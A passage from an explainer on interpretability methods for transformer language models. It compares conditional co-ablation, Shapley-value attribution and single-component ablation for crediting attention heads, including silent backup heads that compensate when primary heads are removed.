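Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing randomly chosen heads in all eight models, by factors from 1.9 to 22.5. But averaged over model families, its factor was 6.7, against 6.9 for the best gradient-based method, which doesn't require knowing which heads were removed. The experiment therefore shows that conditional co-ablation transfers to other models, but not that it works better than gradient-based methods in them. A plausible reason, given in the earlier version of the paper,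 is that induction heads already share the work in the intact model, so the remaining ones aren't hidden before the others are removed.

In GPT-2 Small, the researchers also checked whether the score predicts how much individual heads repair. They tested four kinds of primary head, each with three types of prompt. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

The method takes little compute. GPT-2 Small needs 283 runs over the chosen prompts, which take about six seconds on one graphics processor, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes about six minutes. The main limitation is that someone must first identify the primary heads. Using only one of the name movers hardly reduced the AUC, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced it to 0.74.

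### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Joint ablation shows that P and B together account for an output of 1 without saying how to divide it between them. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a network, let $v(T)$ be the output when only the components in the set $T$ are working. We switch the components on one at a time in a random order and record how much each raises the output. A component's Shapley value is its average over all orders. With $n$ components in the set $A$,

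$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

For P and B, $v$ is 0 when neither works and 1 otherwise. In each of the two possible orders, the component that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so P and B each get ½.

B gets half the credit for an answer to which it contributed nothing, because Shapley's rule always gives equal shares to any two components that are interchangeable in $v$. The function lists what each combination of components would produce, but not which component acted in the intact run. If P had eight full backups, its share would drop to one ninth.

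| Procedure in the small case | P | B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each component alone | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it and hold the other at its intact value | 1 | 0 |
| Insert its original output into a run on an altered prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Remove it after the other has been removed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Separate ablation ignores the interaction of 1, Shapley's rule splits it evenly, freezing gives all of it to the component that was active, and conditional co-ablation, with P as the primary set, assigns it to B. Freezing is the better choice for finding what produced this answer. Shapley values suit the question of which components give the network its ability to answer, where counting a spare is reasonable.

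In the invented example, where repair is partial, C raises the logit by 1.0 whenever it is added, so its Shapley value is 1.0. A adds 2.0 if it comes before B and 0.6 if it comes after, so its value is 1.3, the average of the sizes of its direct and total effects. B adds 1.4 if it comes before A and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.7. The three values add up to the intact logit of 3.0, as Shapley values always do when the output with no components working is zero. If B were instead an eraser that subtracted 1.4 from A's contribution, A's value would still be 1.3, but B's would be −0.7.

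Computing exact values for 144 heads would require testing about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. *Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou that *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites, makes the computation feasible by sampling combinations. But when components are added in random order, each one joins, on average, when half of the others are still missing. Much of its score therefore describes how it behaves in a badly damaged network, so the objection about unnatural states is more serious here than for a single ablation.

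### When partial repair leaves enough signal

Rushing and Nanda argue that removing components one at a time is often good enough for finding circuits, despite self-repair. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs to it, not measuring the component's exact effect. They found that repair is usually incomplete, and they describe the importance of components as heavily skewed, with a few mattering far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes 2.0 to a logit, most others contribute less than 0.02, and a researcher keeps every head whose removal lowers the logit by at least 0.1. If later components make up for 70 per cent of the large contribution, removing that head still lowers the logit by 0.6, which is well above the threshold for keeping it in the circuit.

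They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for borderline components. If a head contributes 0.3 and later components restore 70 per cent of that, removing the head has a net effect of only 0.09. This falls below the researcher's cutoff, so the head is left out, while a head that contributes 0.15 with no repair is kept. No cutoff can correct for this, because the proportion restored differs greatly from head to head. If it were the same for every head, the ranking would be preserved and a lower cutoff would solve the problem.

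Rushing and Nanda also accept that on narrow tasks repair may be complete or even excessive. This limitation is more serious because researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks. On the indirect-object task, removing some of the 5,000 random groups did about as much damage as removing the three name movers. An ablation search on such a task could miss the heads that supply the answer.

Mueller recommends searching for dependences in more varied data, then testing the results on held-out data that differ from it in controlled ways. This could help identify backup heads as well as primary ones, because the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation.

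The argument from partial repair applies only to components that contribute in the intact model. Removing a silent backup does not change the output, however incomplete its repair would be. A circuit that omits the backup can still describe how the model produced a particular answer, but a developer who relies on that circuit to disable the behaviour will remove too little.
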